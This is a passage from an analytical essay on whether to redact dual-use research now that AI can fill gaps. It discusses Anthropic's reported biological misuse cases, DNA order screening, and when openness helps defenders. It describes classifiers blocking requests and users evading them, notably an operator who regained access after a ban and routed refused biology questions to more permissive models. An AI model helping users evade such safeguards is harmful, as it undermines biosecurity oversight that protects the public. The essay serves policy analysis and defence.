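That change was good for honest users, but it also shows that an editor should not publish a partial method on the assumption that models will keep refusing to complete it. A provider's controls also don't apply to people who run openly downloadable models on their own computers.

### Anthropic's five cases

Monitoring gives providers some evidence about who tries to get around their controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) details the five biological misuse cases mentioned earlier. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

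In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

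The second involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning bird-flu experiments. Anthropic's classifiers limited this work to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier did not block it because the project explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, largely in a medical context, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

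Anthropic says the cases do not point to an imminent threat. It reports that a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The company still concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

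The five cases are limited evidence because Anthropic chose them, outsiders cannot check its account, and none, as Anthropic describes them, was an attempt to complete a redacted paper. They still suggest that controls can reduce the quality of help a determined user gets, as in the bird-flu case, but that such a user may switch to another company's model.

Monitoring can also reveal hidden plans. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague, so Anthropic may have learned more than the people who read those reports. But monitoring could worry an honest scientist with unpublished results, because it requires the company to keep records of what its users write.

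Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily and that no legal guardrails back its decision. Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks.

### Checking DNA orders

Physical controls don't depend on keeping a method secret. Many biological projects require synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Diggans described DNA synthesis as the point where a design on a computer becomes physical. A company that checks its orders can stop someone planning misuse, even if that person has the complete text and an excellent AI model.

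Edward You, who worked for the FBI on the original US guidance, recalls it in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026). The voluntary guidance, issued in 2010, asked companies to check both what customers were ordering and who the customers were. He says the officials and scientists involved knew much more about sequences than about human behaviour, so they put less work into how to judge a buyer's intentions. In hindsight, he would have invited people who understood logistics and the relationships between sellers and customers.

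Two free tools now help companies check orders for dangerous sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces one to a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019 and the other to IBBIS, which started work in 2024. The MIT tool keeps both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences encrypted while it compares them. This protects the customer's trade secrets and addresses an information hazard, because attackers could learn from an unencrypted list which sequences to study.

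The earlier example of a ten-step procedure shows how physical controls differ from redaction. With the full text, 1,000 attempts produced about 100 successes. Suppose screening halves *p*, the chance that a reader with the full text succeeds. (The size of the effect is invented.)

| Reader | Successes prevented by redaction | Successes prevented by halving *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers 30% of steps, one guess each | 97 | 50 |
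| Recovers 90% of steps, one guess each | 27 | 50 |
| Guesses right 30% of the time, ten checked guesses per step | 8 | 50 |

Redaction works better than screening when readers can rarely fill in what was removed. As models improve, redaction becomes less useful, while screening remains as useful as before unless the models also make the physical work easier. Screening also leaves the full text available to defenders and doesn't draw attention to a missing passage.

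The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. It recommends that the United States require screening and customer checks for private orders as well as federally funded ones, and license sensitive laboratory equipment. It also warns that excessive regulation could slow medical research.

Honest laboratories bear much of the burden. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* points out that compliance work falls unevenly across universities and even across individual laboratories. A large institution may have staff for it, but at a small one it may fall to a scientist who would otherwise be doing experiments.

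Screening is only one possible barrier. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report of August 2026 that recommends nine mutually reinforcing measures. They include limits on information and materials, better detection of misuse, and a public-health system strong enough to discourage attacks. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which would leave some time to build these defences. Software has no similar protection, and an attacker there rarely needs to buy anything that a supplier could refuse to sell.

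### When openness favours defenders

The remaining alternative is to publish everything. Doing so has always let other people find mistakes, reproduce the results and build on them. A newer argument is that if attackers can use AI to reconstruct a missing step, withholding it mainly hinders defenders.

Defenders are often in a worse position than attackers to use the same models. A biologist at a public laboratory will normally accept a provider's refusal, while the operator in Anthropic's first case sent refused questions to another model. Defenders also need more reliable answers, because an attacker can try a reconstruction that might be wrong, but a hospital or a power company cannot safely base its protection on one.

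The number of defenders matters too. Suppose 500 organisations each need a withheld detail to protect themselves, five attackers want it, and each party has an independent 90% chance of reconstructing it. About 50 organisations remain unprotected, and at least one attacker almost certainly succeeds. Redaction would be a poor choice here, even though the detail is equally hard for both sides to reconstruct.

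The argument for publishing the details is much weaker if a small number of organisations can protect everyone else. A vaccine manufacturer may need details that the people it vaccinates do not, and a few dozen DNA companies can install a fix for the whole industry. Authors can give the details to these defenders privately. This is probably why delay and managed access suited Microsoft's study better than they would have suited the H5N1 papers, which flu laboratories in many countries wanted to use.

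The case for openness is therefore strongest for software once a patch is out, because the patch already helps attackers and thousands of separate teams may have to check that they are safe. Anthropic's September report goes further and calls "security through obscurity" no longer viable for anything connected to the internet. The report was discussing unusual computer systems, which AI models make easier for attackers to understand, rather than the publication of research, but defenders who relied on attackers' ignorance face much the same problem in both cases.

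The case is also good in cryptography when attackers lack the machine they need and every organisation has to replace its own systems. In biology, it is strongest for routine methods that models can already describe and for data that laboratories need during an outbreak.

Early publication can help even when the subject is sensitive. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought that researchers were well placed to respond to the problem because they had already documented it. The study had told people about the problem without releasing every detail, so his comment supports that kind of disclosure more than full publication.

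There is little security argument for releasing unpublished biological data that no model can infer and for which no defence exists. Several participants in the National Academies workshop who favoured openness made an exception for such work. One wanted openness to be the default unless the research could substantially increase the risk of a pandemic.
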